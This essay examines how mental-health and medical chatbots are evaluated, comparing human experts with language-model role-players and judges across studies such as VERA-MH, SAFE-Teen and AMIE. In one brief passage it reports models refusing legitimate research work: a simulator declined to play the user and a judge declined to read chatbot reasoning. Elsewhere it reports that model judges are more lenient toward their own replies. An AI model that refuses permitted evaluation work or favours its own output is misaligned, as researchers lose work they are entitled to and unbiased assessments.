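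The hardest objection to answer is the cost of experts' time. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) reports a median session of about 25 minutes, with about 20 spent on the conversation and less than three on the evaluation form, although its clinicians were interviewing a simulated patient instead of playing one. *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), a later Google study with educators as role-players, lists the expense of experts among its main limitations. Dividing the jobs doesn't save the whole 20 minutes, because a separate judge has to read the transcript. Still, most of that time is well spent only if the expert uses it to look for faults.

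## The case for handing one or both jobs to a language model

A language model can play a suicidal fifteen-year-old thousands of times without anyone having to spend a working day in the role. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) rejected human role-players for their test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users because they thought that asking people to pretend to be in crisis raised ethical questions and was too expensive on a large scale. Some distress remains, because people still have to check the results. The clinicians who read VERA-MH's simulated conversations had access to their employer's mental health support while they worked.

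Large numbers of conversations also let an evaluator see which users a chatbot fails. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations. Replies to simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder were generally safe, but less so when those users wanted an emotional bond with the chatbot or help with a risky plan. A study with a few dozen conversations could easily have missed that exception.

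A model judge also scores consistently. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, four models each scored the same 90 conversations five times, and each model's runs agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 or higher. If a chatbot's score drops after an update, the developer can largely rule out that the judge became harsher. This holds only while the judging model stays the same, and Belli and colleagues warn that companies can change closed models without notice.

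Software can also copy a conversation at any point and continue each copy differently. An actor who wants to know what happens when the user turns down help has to start again, and the chatbot will probably answer differently from the first message on. Suppose the quality of a conversation is *h* + *m*, where *h* depends on everything up to the offer of help and *m* on how the user responds to it. The difference in quality between two separate conversations is

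(*h*₁ − *h*₂) + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)

Two copies share the same history, so the first bracket is zero. Only the effect of the user's response remains, apart from chance variation in the later replies.

Weilnhammer and colleagues used this to test whether one bad reply leads to more. They took about 500 conversations in which a chatbot had given a seriously concerning reply, copied each one, and replaced that reply in the copy with a safer one. The chatbot's next replies were less concerning in the edited copies, and the difference lasted for all five turns the team generated.

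### How VERA-MH tests a chatbot

VERA-MH is an open-source test from Spring Health, a US mental health company. A user simulator receives a persona that describes who the user is, their risk of suicide and how openly they talk about it. The May 2026 version has 100 personas, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk and ten at no risk as a control group. The simulator talks to the chatbot for up to 30 turns, and Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona.

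A model judge then scores each conversation on whether the chatbot detected a possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, kept the conversation supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. It rates each of these five dimensions as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

The judge produces these ratings by answering up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, about specific failures, starting with the most serious. The first "yes" settles the rating for that dimension, and the judge moves on to the next. The developer can then see which failure caused a bad rating without relying on the judge's explanation of its score.

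The first version was simpler and worked badly. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, gave the judge the conversation and the whole rubric at once, and compared its ratings with those of 15 clinicians. The judge matched individual clinicians in 60 percent of ratings on how supportive the chatbot was, but only 41 percent on how well the chatbot asked about suicide. It was also too lenient. In 143 cases it chose "best practice" where a clinician saw a missed opportunity or a neutral response, compared with 162 cases where both chose "best practice". The clinicians were inconsistent in this round too, so not every mismatch was the judge's error.

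*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* tested a revised judge. Three models each played ten personas with three chatbots, producing 90 conversations. Six Spring Health clinicians rated the conversations on a 30-item form, three clinicians per conversation, without knowing which chatbot they were reading. The model judge received the same items and instructions. Measured against the clinicians' majority rating, GPT-4o had an alpha of 0.81, and three other model judges ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. By GPT-4o's ratings, in half of the conversations the chatbot failed to check properly whether the user was suicidal or unsafe.

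These figures are for a version with ten personas and at most 20 turns. They don't measure how well a judge performs on the longer conversations and wider range of users in the current version.

The VERA-MH judge can also work without the user simulator, by scoring real conversations from a chatbot already in use.

### How SAFE-Teen branches a conversation

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) makes more use of copying. Twelve US clinicians contributed to the test, mainly by producing 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17. Each scenario included the teenager's situation, an opening message, facts to reveal later and what a safe reply should include. A second clinician checked that it was realistic. The clinicians also helped the team refine 22 safety criteria over 11 rounds of review.

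A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the teenager. It wrote each message in response to the chatbot, but followed the clinicians' plan for what should come up and when. Other models watched for moments when the chatbot asked about something the teenager had held back, offered help, or refused a request. The software then split the conversation into branches. After an offer of help, the teenager accepted in one branch and declined in another. After a refusal, the teenager might accept it, ask again in a different way, or use emotional pressure.

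This turned the 106 scenarios into 983 versions. The team ran them on 18 chatbots, with and without an instruction that the user was a teenager and that safety came first, and collected 32,555 conversations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then scored each conversation on one criterion at a time, as a pass, a partial pass or a fail.

The instruction cut the overall failure rate from 43.3 to 24.9 percent. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 percent, but chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52 percent of the time with or without the instruction. Comparing the branches showed that the user's behavior also matters. Without the instruction, a teenager who kept pressing after a refusal raised the failure rate by about 12 percentage points for mental health diagnoses and for help with substance misuse. Declining outside help raised failures on emotional dependence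 by 17.6 points. A few human role-players could have discovered that chatbots give in under pressure, but measuring the effect for 18 chatbots took thousands of matched conversations.

The overall failure rates are higher than the share of conversations that went wrong, because a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any branch. This also magnifies the judge's mistakes. A scenario has about nine versions on average. If the judge wrongly failed 2 percent of safe conversations, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false failure in nine branches would be

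1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17 percent

The real effect is probably smaller, because many criteria don't apply in every branch and the judge is likely to repeat its mistakes across similar conversations. Comparisons between branches are more reliable, because the same judge scores both sides.

Models can also refuse the work. One user simulator in the VERA-MH study refused to play the user. When Mock and colleagues wanted to analyze the chatbots' written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to read it, so they had to use an older model.

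### What experts do instead

The forerunner of these tests gave its model judge a much narrower job. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues had one model play patients from 2,000 written cases, while the model under test interviewed them and gave a diagnosis. A third model decided only whether that diagnosis and the correct one named the same disease. Medical experts read a sample of the conversations to check whether the simulated patient had invented facts or used medical jargon, and whether the grading was reliable. GPT-4 did worse when it had to interview the patient, a weakness that exam questions had not revealed. It chose the right diagnosis from four options in 82 percent of cases after reading a summary, but in 63 percent after an interview. Without the four options, it got 26 percent right after an interview.

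The model judges in VERA-MH and SAFE-Teen answer much broader questions, such as whether a chatbot was supportive or encouraged emotional dependence. Experts now write the scenarios and the rubric beforehand and audit a sample of the models' output afterwards.

| Study | What experts wrote | What experts checked | How well the model judge matched them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Personas and rubric | 90 conversations, three clinicians each | Alpha of 0.77 to 0.82 with the majority |
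| Mock and colleagues | Scenarios, and advice on the criteria | 30 conversations, three clinicians each | 91 percent of majority ratings; alpha of 0.63 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 30 user profiles | 375 single exchanges, one to three doctors each | Correlation of 0.49 with individual doctors |
| Tu and colleagues | Cases and rating instructions | 318 conversations, three specialists each | About as close to the median ranking as a single specialist |

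Having experts write criteria for a model judge to apply makes their time go further, but it also makes their mistakes matter more. An ambiguous criterion can affect every conversation, whereas a clinician who misreads a transcript spoils one score. A fixed list of criteria also limits what the judge can find. An expert reading a conversation may notice a problem that nobody thought to include, which is one reason to keep auditing after the judge passes its first test.

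### How closely model judges match experts

In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o had an alpha of 0.81 against the majority rating of three clinicians, while the individual clinicians had an alpha of 0.77 with one another. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority is a steadier target than an individual. When the researchers added GPT-4o to the clinicians as another rater, the alpha for the whole group was 0.76. This is still a good result, because the model fitted in about as well as another clinician would have.

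SAFE-Teen's 91 percent also needs some unpacking. Ten clinicians rated the 30 conversations before seeing the model's ratings. At least two of the three agreed on 612 combinations of a conversation and a criterion, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched this majority on 91 percent of them. GPT-6.1 Sol managed 89 percent, so the team chose Claude. However, most of these combinations were cases where the criterion didn't apply, for example because the conversation had nothing to do with eating disorders. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for such easy matches:

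α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Claude agreed with the majority 91 percent of the time, but its alpha of 0.63 implies that chance alone would have produced about 76 percent agreement.

Alpha was 0.66 on the 58 combinations where both Claude and the majority rated the reply itself, higher than the 0.55 among the clinicians across all combinations. But 58 ratings across 22 criteria average fewer than three per criterion. The team also used these 30 conversations to choose the judge and revise the rubric, so it had no fresh sample for testing the final version.

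Weilnhammer and colleagues collected 488 ratings from 27 doctors of how concerning a chatbot's replies were. They subtracted each doctor's average to remove differences in how harshly the doctors rated. The model judge's scores then correlated with a doctor's at 0.49, while two doctors' scores correlated at 0.41. The doctors had verified medical licenses, but none of the ten who reported a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist also scored 270 whole conversations and agreed with the judge more closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement), but he was hardly an independent check because he had helped design the study.

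In the AMIE study, AMIE itself was the automated judge. For each of four criteria, Tu and colleagues gave it five example conversations with human ratings and had it explain those ratings. It then used the examples to score new conversations. The team checked how often AMIE ranked the two consultations for a case in the same order as the specialists' median score did, counting ties. AMIE matched that order about as often as individual specialists did.

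That comparison put AMIE at a slight disadvantage, because each specialist's own score had helped set the median. But AMIE was also rating its own consultations against those of physicians, and the specialists usually preferred AMIE's too, so a judge that favored AMIE for the wrong reasons could still have matched many of their rankings. The team later used the same method to confirm that AMIE's practice conversations had improved after AMIE criticized them. If AMIE overvalues some habit, such as writing at length, its criticism could make the habit more common, and its ratings could then count that change as an improvement.

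### From agreement to replacement

If a model judge agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another, it may be reasonable to let it replace one member of a panel of three. Replacing all three is a bigger step, because experts partly correct one another's errors, while repeat runs of the same model mostly make the same errors, as the alphas above 0.9 show. Using different models should help more than rerunning one. The four VERA-MH judges agreed with one another at 0.78, about as well as the clinicians did, so their errors were at least not identical.

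Experts who disagree a lot are also easier to match. The correlations from Weilnhammer and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how good their model judge is. If two doctors' scores correlate at 0.41 and their errors are independent, each doctor's scores have a correlation of √0.41, or 0.64, with the view that doctors share. Dividing the judge's correlation with the doctors, 0.49, by 0.64 gives its correlation with that shared view, about 0.77. The average of two doctors' scores would reach 0.76, and the average of three would reach 0.82. By this estimate, the model is as good as two of these doctors but not quite as good as three. A group of calibrated psychiatrists would probably agree more with one another and be harder to match. The estimate also goes up if the model shares a mistaken view with the doctors.

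Models can introduce biases of their own. When Weilnhammer and colleagues used four of the tested chatbots as judges, each was more lenient towards its own replies than the other judges were, so a judge's severity no longer cancels out when two chatbots are compared. The researchers found no general leniency towards other models from the same company. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest chatbot they tested, had talked to users played by the same model, and a larger Claude model had judged the conversations. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Sonnet's average concern score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale of 1 to 10. That was still below the runner-up's 3.0, but the team didn't retest the other eight chatbots with GPT-5, so the real gap is uncertain.

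Agreement may also weaken as chatbots change. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o's alpha with the clinicians was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o but only 0.71 on conversations with the newer Gemini 3. The other judges showed a similar pattern, and the clinicians also agreed with each other most on the GPT-4o conversations, so GPT-4o's favoritism toward its own replies probably doesn't explain the gap. During practice, the clinicians had found it harder to agree about longer replies that did several things at once. A judge that passes a test on one generation of chatbots therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

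A judge is hardest to validate on rare but severe failures. In the 90 conversations, GPT-4o found only two cases in which a chatbot shared information about suicide methods. Missing both would have barely changed its overall agreement with the clinicians. To show with 95 percent confidence that a judge catches at least 95 percent of such failures, an evaluator would need to test it on 59 real examples with no misses, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5 percent. At a rate of two in 90, experts would have to read about 2,700 conversations to find that many.

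Evaluators can create bad examples instead. Weilnhammer and colleagues told a chatbot to write some replies that were as harmful as possible and others that were safe, and a model judge separated the two almost perfectly. But replies written to be as bad as possible are probably much easier to recognize than subtle failures in otherwise kind and sensible answers.

For the broader category of high potential for harm, the VERA-MH judges caught only 77 to 85 percent of the cases that a majority of clinicians identified. In 1,350 comparisons with individual clinicians, GPT-4o missed 61 high-harm ratings and raised 53 false alarms, where the clinician gave a less serious rating. About 24 percent of the clinicians' ratings were high-harm. If only 1 percent of ratings deserved that label, as might happen with ordinary users, the same error rates would make about six in seven alarms false. Experts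 would then need to read the flagged conversations, plus a random sample of the others to look for misses.

A judge can also agree well overall while being wrong about particular groups. For *CuBEs* (October 2026), Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji recruited 60 laypeople, five for each of 12 countries. Each read 31 short exchanges adapted to their country and decided whether the AI had shown a behavior such as stereotyping or political bias. The majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one of the 11 underlying questions the exchanges tested. In scenarios that invoked a stereotype, for example, majorities in Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines said the AI had shown bias, while majorities elsewhere said it had done so only partly or not at all.

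The two best model judges agreed with these majorities at about 0.63 on weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure that treats near misses as smaller errors. Annotators from the same country agreed with one another at only 0.28, although here too the judges were compared with a majority, which is steadier than an individual. More importantly, Ayad and colleagues found that the judges' answers varied less between countries than people's did, which adding more judges with the same tendency wouldn't fix.

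The study is weak evidence about any one country, because five people are too few to represent Nigeria or France. It also used only English, and a language model wrote both the exchanges and the reasons attached to each possible answer. Human experts can have the same problem. The VERA-MH clinicians all worked for one company, and SAFE-Teen's were all based in the US. But an evaluator can broaden a human panel by recruiting judges from the places where people will use the chatbot, as the AMIE study did when it matched specialists to cases by region.

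## Whether people playing a part behave like users

Even when separate experts judge the transcripts, their scores describe how the system treated role-players. If role-players explain their problems more clearly than users do, or volunteer facts that users would leave out, the evaluation is easier for the system than actual use.

### How trainers prepare a simulated patient

Medical schools have decades of practice in training people to play patients. In *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)*, Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues (2017) recommend that trainers first screen recruits for conflicts of interest and for roles that could distress them, and let anyone turn a role down. Trainers should then prepare recruits for questions that the scenario pack doesn't cover and have them practice repeatedly with feedback. They should also check that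 each person plays a case the same way every time, and that different people play it alike.

How closely the performances need to match depends on the purpose. In teaching, a person playing a patient can respond more freely to the student than in a high-stakes exam. An evaluator comparing two chatbots needs the strictness of an exam, while one looking for unexpected failures may prefer the freedom of teaching.

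The amount of training simulated patients get varies widely between medical schools, according to *Experiences of simulated patients in providing feedback in communication skills teaching*. *Optimizing evidence-based practice implementation* reports that the University of Pittsburgh gives new simulated patients 16 hours of general training, and that for one study of opioid prescribing they also got their case materials a week ahead and trained on the specific case. In *An educational intervention to facilitate appropriate subspecialty referrals*, the role-players rehearsed with a senior cardiology fellow, who stood in for the doctors they would later meet, until the answers were standardized. In *Standardized Patient Simulation Using SBIRT (Screening, Brief Intervention, and Referral for Treatment)*, the team held a practice session at least two weeks before the event and went over the script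 again just before it started.

### A brief for a test outside medicine

Most of this carries over to other subjects. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot can help the victim of a bank fraud that is still going on. The brief might look like this:

| Part of the brief | Instructions to the role-player |
|---|---|
| Who you are | Martin, 67, a retired bus driver. You are polite and a little embarrassed, and you write short messages without much punctuation. |
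| Your first message | "my bank rang and said my savings arent safe, how do i open a new account quickly" |
| Say if the chatbot asks about the call | The caller knew your name and wants you to move the money today. |
| Reveal only if the chatbot asks directly | You have already sent £400. You have installed an app that lets the caller see your screen. |
| What you don't know | Whether the call really came from your bank. You didn't check. |
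| If the chatbot calls it a scam | Doubt it once ("but he knew my name"), then accept it. |
| If the chatbot asks about anything else | Give a dull, ordinary answer, and note it down so you can repeat it next time. |

The two facts Martin holds back matter most, because a chatbot that doesn't know about the £400 can't tell him to try to get it back. In rehearsal, a colleague can play the chatbot and ask every awkward question they can think of. Checking for drift (gradual departures from the brief) is easier than in a medical exam because the whole conversation is in writing. For each withheld fact, someone marks whether the person playing Martin revealed it before or after the chatbot asked.

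### Sixteen simulated patients in a high-stakes exam

Even experienced role-players depart from their briefs. Baig, Beran and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, studied an exam that helped decide which of 142 foreign-trained doctors could enter residency in Alberta, Canada. Candidates took it in four parallel groups, so each case needed four people to play the same patient. The researchers filmed the 16 simulated patients at four of the ten stations, and also filmed one of the cases at a second site. Two physicians compared six recordings of each simulated patient with the training guidelines, and a third settled disagreements.

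Baig and colleagues found that players were 42 to 89 percent accurate, depending on the player and the case. An earlier study by Tamblyn and colleagues had found 93 percent. However, the newer totals are misleading. One item recorded whether the patient gave information before the candidate asked for it. A "yes" on this item means the player made a mistake, but the totals count it as a success. In a case of ectopic pregnancy, the player with the highest total (72 percent) also volunteered the most information. Counting those answers as mistakes would put her near the bottom.

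The individual items are more useful. That player volunteered details of the patient's main complaint in all six of her recordings, and none of the others who played the case ever did. Players of this patient also volunteered her gynecological history, an important clue to the diagnosis, in 20 of 36 recordings, and partly volunteered it in another five. In the chest pain case, players made this kind of error in only one of 24 recordings. Because the errors clustered in particular cases and people, an average error rate is a poor guide to how fair a given station was.

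Most of the other differences between players were in their faces and bodies. In the ectopic pregnancy case, only one player's abdomen clearly looked swollen, as the script required, although camera angles made some of these signs hard to judge. Text chat avoids this problem, but live video of the kind Nagda and colleagues used does not. Role-players can also differ in how they write. If the script calls for a frightened user who types badly and one role-player writes in neat paragraphs, the chatbot gets messages unlike those the scripted user would send.

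Baig and colleagues found that portrayal didn't change over the day and thought that candidates' scores were probably unaffected. But they didn't have the scores, and a consistent portrayal is still unfair if the player makes the same mistake all day.

### How one role-player shifts every score

The earlier formula for a judge's score needs another term to account for this:

*q* − *s* + *a* + *e*

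Here *a* is how much easier a particular role-player makes the case. Every system that meets this role-player on this case gets the same *a*, so adding conversations or judges doesn't average it out. Inter-rater reliability can't reveal it either, because all the judges read the same leaked fact. The evaluator needs more role-players, or someone to compare the transcripts with the brief. If 20 role-players share the work equally, one careless role-player affects about a twentieth of the conversations, compared with half if there are only two.

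In a crossover, *a* cancels if it helps both systems equally, but a leaked fact helps the worse system more. Suppose one chatbot would ask Martin about money already sent in 90 percent of conversations, and another in 50 percent. The role-player blurts it out first in a fraction *p* of conversations, and the judge gives credit whenever the chatbot learns the fact. The gap between the chatbots is then

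(1 − *p*) × (0.9 − 0.5)

If the role-player volunteers the information half the time, a 40-point gap between the chatbots shrinks to 20. If it happens every time, the chatbots look identical. Giving credit only for asking doesn't solve the problem, because a chatbot has no reason to ask about something it has just been told.

### AMIE with actors and with patients

A role-player can follow the brief perfectly and still be unlike a user. Brodeur and colleagues, who include several members of the original AMIE team, write that actors don't fully capture the variety in how patients communicate, how much they understand about health and technology, or how anxious they are. In their Boston study, two of the 114 patients who started a chat wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their records, a situation few scenario packs would include. One concern was related to pregnancy and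 the other to mental health, so both patients had to leave the study.

The analysis covered 98 patients who chatted with AMIE and then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner. Its results agreed with some findings from the actor studies more than with others.

| Result with actors | Result with patients |
|---|---|
| Physicians rated AMIE's conversations highly | Held: on every criterion, they rated most conversations favorably |
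| AMIE usually listed the right diagnosis | Held: it was on the list in 90 percent of cases, in the top three in 75 percent, and first in 56 percent |
| AMIE diagnosed better than primary care physicians | Not repeated: no significant difference in the quality of the lists |
| AMIE proposed better plans | Not repeated: similar on safety and appropriateness, but the clinic's plans were more practical and cost-effective |
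| Actors rated the conversations highly | Partly held: patients' ratings were mostly favorable but lower than the actors' |
| Actors trusted AMIE | Did not hold: fewer than half of patients thought it honest and trustworthy, or thought it would keep their information confidential |

The loss of AMIE's lead over physicians in the clinic is only weak evidence that actors behave differently from real patients. The clinic's staff could examine the patient, read the medical record and see AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. In the actor studies, both sides had worked from the same kind of conversation. The 90 percent figure also needs some caution, because no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. In those cases, the diagnosis often came from a clinician who might have read AMIE's suggestions first. However, AMIE's accuracy was also high in the 46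 cases with a confirming test.

The results on trust are harder to explain away. An actor has nothing to lose if an invented history of gallstones leaks, so an actor's answer to a question about confidentiality is mostly a guess about how a real patient would feel. The lower ratings for empathy and handling concerns fit the same explanation, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest that they may reflect a basic limit of simulated consultations. The lower ratings from patients are more striking because their version of AMIE ran on newer models than the original.

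The patients weren't typical users either. They all needed a laptop or desktop computer, had already been through the clinic's triage, and knew that a physician was watching. They were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients often needed more time because they typed slowly and had long medication lists. So the gap between actors and the general public is probably wider than this study could show.

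A common worry is that actors hand over the important facts too neatly. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), an early version of the AMIE study with 149 cases, includes an indirect test. The researchers cut the conversations short at different points and had AMIE diagnose from what remained. Accuracy stopped improving within about ten turns, as it would if actors gave the essentials straight away. But AMIE also produced accurate lists of possible diagnoses early in its conversations with the Boston patients, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the actors were unrealistic.

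### When members of the public describe the problem

An Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public used language models for help with medical scenarios, gives a stronger reason to worry. According to the publisher's summary in Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read the conversations in 30 cases and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information in return. Bean and colleagues concluded that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated interactions predict the problems that appear when people use these systems.

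The participants also worked from scenarios, so illness can't explain what they left out. They differed from AMIE's actors in their preparation. Trainers correct simulated patients who leave out a key symptom, so the patients describe the case properly by the time the exam starts. Users get no rehearsal, and they often don't know which of their symptoms matter. The training that makes role-players consistent may therefore remove the mistakes that are most important to include in a safety test.

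A more capable chatbot could ask for the missing facts, so incomplete descriptions may do less harm as models improve. But evaluators can find that out only if some users in the test leave things out. They can write common omissions and misunderstandings into the scenario packs, or run part of the test with untrained people, who are less suitable for comparing systems but make their own mistakes.

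### Realism ratings for user simulators

Barrows wanted acting that a skilled clinician couldn't detect. Developers of user simulators mostly use a similar test, in which experts read conversations and say how real the user seems.

For SAFE-Teen, Mock and colleagues tried seven models as the teenager and had four clinicians compare the two finalists. The clinicians gave 24 ratings to ten conversations without knowing which model had produced each one. GPT-5.6 Terra received seven "very realistic" ratings and five "mostly realistic" ones. GPT-5.4 Mini received four "very realistic" ratings, seven "mostly realistic" and one "mixed". If the two models were equally good and the ratings independent, a gap of at least three "very realistic" ratings would still appear about 30 percent of the time. The test showed that neither model was hopeless at playing a teenager, but not which was better. The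 clinicians also knew that all the conversations were simulated, and no teenagers checked them.

Weilnhammer and colleagues collected more ratings for their audit with simulated vulnerable users. 27 clinicians rated realism at an average of 4.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. They chose "reads as genuine" in 44 percent of ratings and "clearly artificial" in only 1 percent. But they were rating single exchanges, and the researchers had instructed the simulator to steer the chatbot towards unsafe replies. Each message can be believable even if few people would keep pushing for unsafe replies for ten turns.

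Ratings of authenticity also depend on who gives them. In *AI-Simulated Clinical Consultations*, Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 play patients or their parents in four cases from a children's medicine exam. Patient volunteers agreed that GPT-3.5 was authentic in ten of 12 ratings, but clinicians agreed in only six. The clinicians thought it changed its mind too easily. Reviewers also found it too eager to talk. When the doctor asked a teenager who had harmed herself what had happened, she gave the cause, the method and her regrets in one cheerful reply that began "Yeah, sure." Newer models may hesitate more convincingly, but the two groups disagreed about the same conversations.

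### What a reader can't see

The best evidence on the limits of these ratings comes from customer service. For *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on about 88,000 real support chats from a telecommunications company. Sixteen volunteers then compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real. On the Elo scale, which converts such comparisons into ratings, real conversations scored 1,111 for realism and those from the best simulator scored 1,103. That gap means volunteers should pick the real conversation as more realistic about 51 percent of the time.

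Veyret and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell real conversations from simulated ones. For the same simulator, it was right 97.7 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two sets were indistinguishable.

Part of that figure may come from oddities in the support agent's replies, since the model played both sides of these conversations. When the simulator instead wrote a single customer message inside a real conversation, accuracy fell to 77.9 percent, still well above chance. Veyret and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may also rely on details that don't matter for testing a chatbot. Their volunteers weren't all support experts, so they may have missed unrealistic steps in solving the technical problem.

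Another explanation is more troubling for evaluators. Every simulated conversation can be plausible while the whole set is wrong. Suppose 30 percent of real users leave out a crucial fact and a simulator never does. A reader who sees one complete description has no reason to object, because most real users also give one. Now suppose the chatbot fails in 40 percent of conversations where the fact is missing and in 5 percent of the rest. Its failure rate with real users is

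0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%

but the simulation puts it at 5 percent. No number of realism ratings on single conversations would reveal the difference. Someone has to count how often the fact is missing in each set.

A model is no more reliable as a judge of realism. Veyret and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate how coherent the customers were, and it gave its own simulated customers 4.98 out of 5 and the real ones 4.52. Yet the volunteers rated GPT-4o mini's conversations the least realistic, and the classifier identified every one as simulated. Its messages were long and well written, unlike those of most real customers. SAFE-Teen also instructs a general-purpose model instead of training one on real users' messages. Its model is much newer and was told to write like a teenager texting, but its realism check couldn't show whether this solved the problem.

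Actors might not pass the classifier's test either. None of these studies ran it on actors, and 20 people working from tidy briefs could easily leave patterns of their own. Simulators have an advantage in following instructions because software can check every message. In SAFE-Teen, a second model checked whether the teenager had disclosed as much as the plan called for, and the simulator could try again up to three times. The simulated patient in Alberta gave away her main complaint in six recordings, and no one corrected her.

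Giving the same scenarios to untrained people and comparing the results is a more useful check on either kind of role-player than a realism rating. The evaluator can compare how often users reveal each important fact, how often they accept bad advice, and how the chatbots rank. A simulator that sounds slightly artificial but matches untrained people on these measures is more useful than one that convinces every reader but always mentions important facts such as the £400.

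## Whether more credentialed judges reach different verdicts

In a divided design, the judges' credentials could change the result in three ways. Specialists may differ from laypeople in *severity*, giving every conversation a lower score. They may differ in *ranking*, disagreeing about which system is best. They may also differ in *detection*, noticing errors that laypeople can't see, such as a drug dose ten times too high. These effects overlap, because a layperson who misses errors also scores too generously and favors whichever system makes more of them.

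### Harsher and more lenient judges

The clearest comparison comes from a practice exam in Karachi for doctors training in obstetrics and gynecology. Yousuf and Yousuf (2019), in *Agreement between simulated patients and faculty*, tested the communication skills of 32 trainees at six stations. The tasks included telling a woman that her baby was stillborn. At each station, three people scored the trainee on the same form: a specialist in the subject, a faculty member from another field (usually an anesthetist or surgeon), and the simulated patient. The specialists gave a mean score of 49.2, the other faculty 53.7 and the simulated patients 65.2.

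All three groups scored the same performances, so the differences come from the raters. But unlike the specialists, the simulated patients had no medical training and were talking to the trainee themselves. The 4.5-point gap between the two faculty groups is a better guide to the effect of subject expertise, because neither group took part in the conversation.

The simulated patients' averages also ranged from about 51 at one station to 79 at another, while the specialists' ranged only from 45 to 56. Some simulated patients were probably much more generous than others, so an evaluator couldn't correct their scores by subtracting 16 points from each.

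Examiners with higher credentials don't always mark more strictly. Chong, Taylor and colleagues (2018), in *Examiner seniority and experience are associated with bias when scoring communication*, compared the marks that 237 examiners gave 517 medical students in Sydney. Specialists and generalists gave nearly identical scores. Senior doctors were harsher than junior ones on communication, but by less than 0.2 points on a scale where neighboring grades were two points apart. Each student had only one examiner per station, so the study can show whether groups of examiners differ in average severity, but not whether they rank students differently or detect different things.

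Differences between individual examiners seem to matter more. Homer (2023), in *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, attributes 34 percent of the variation in exam scores to how strict the examiner was. In a review of such effects, *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, Chong, Taylor and colleagues (2017) describe an exam in which adjusting the communication scores for examiner severity moved 11 percent of candidates across the pass mark.

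When the same judge scores both systems in an AI evaluation, the judge's severity doesn't affect the comparison, but it does affect pass marks and failure rates. Suppose a chatbot's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and scores below 60 fail. The failure rate is then 16 percent, but judges who are five points harsher would put it at 31 percent for the same chatbot.

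Judges can also differ in how far apart they place good and bad performances, which explains another 7 percent of the variation in Homer's data. If a judge's score is *b* × *q* − *s*, where *b* measures this spread, the gap between two systems is

*b* × (*q*₁ − *q*₂)

The better system still comes out ahead, but the size of its lead depends on the judge.

### Who comes out best

In Karachi, the specialists' scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of each of the other two groups. If scores follow a bell curve, two raters with that correlation put a random pair of trainees in the same order with a probability of

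½ + arcsin(0.84) ÷ π ≈ 82 percent

compared with 50 percent by chance. Two specialists might not have done any better, but each station had only one, so the study can't show this.

An evaluator comparing two AI systems usually cares about averages over many conversations. Disagreements about individual conversations mostly cancel out in those averages, unless laypeople consistently like something about one system, such as its longer replies.

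In the Calgary study, the simulated patients' and physicians' scores had a correlation of only 0.4, which by the same formula means they ranked about 63 percent of pairs in the same order. This seems to be a bigger difference in ranking, but it could come partly from the tasks, because the simulated patients marked examinations of the knee and spleen while the physicians marked other tasks, such as assessing chest pain.

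McLaughlin and colleagues found that only the physicians' marks predicted scores on the later written exam. Each extra percentage point from the physicians went with an exam score 0.88 points higher. However, the exam tested problem-solving on paper, and someone could judge very well how a student examines a knee without knowing which students will do well on multiple-choice questions.

Judges can also agree on average and still reach different verdicts. At three history-taking stations of the 2003 Canadian licensing exam, trained health care workers scored candidates alongside the physicians. *A comparison of physician examiners and trained assessors* (Humphrey-Murto, Smee and colleagues, 2005) found no significant difference in average scores, but if the physicians' decisions are taken as correct, the trained assessors would have misclassified 14 to 25 percent of candidates as passing or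 failing. Since the averages were similar, they must have scored some candidates too high and others too low. A second physician would probably have reversed some of the decisions too. Humphrey-Murto and colleagues supported using trained assessors for checklists but not for overall ratings.

### Errors a layperson can't see

In their 2017 review, Chong and colleagues suggest why overall ratings are harder for people without medical training. Laypeople may not realize that a candidate's question helps to rule out a particular diagnosis, so they give no credit for it. The same lack of knowledge could also lead them to miss a mistake.

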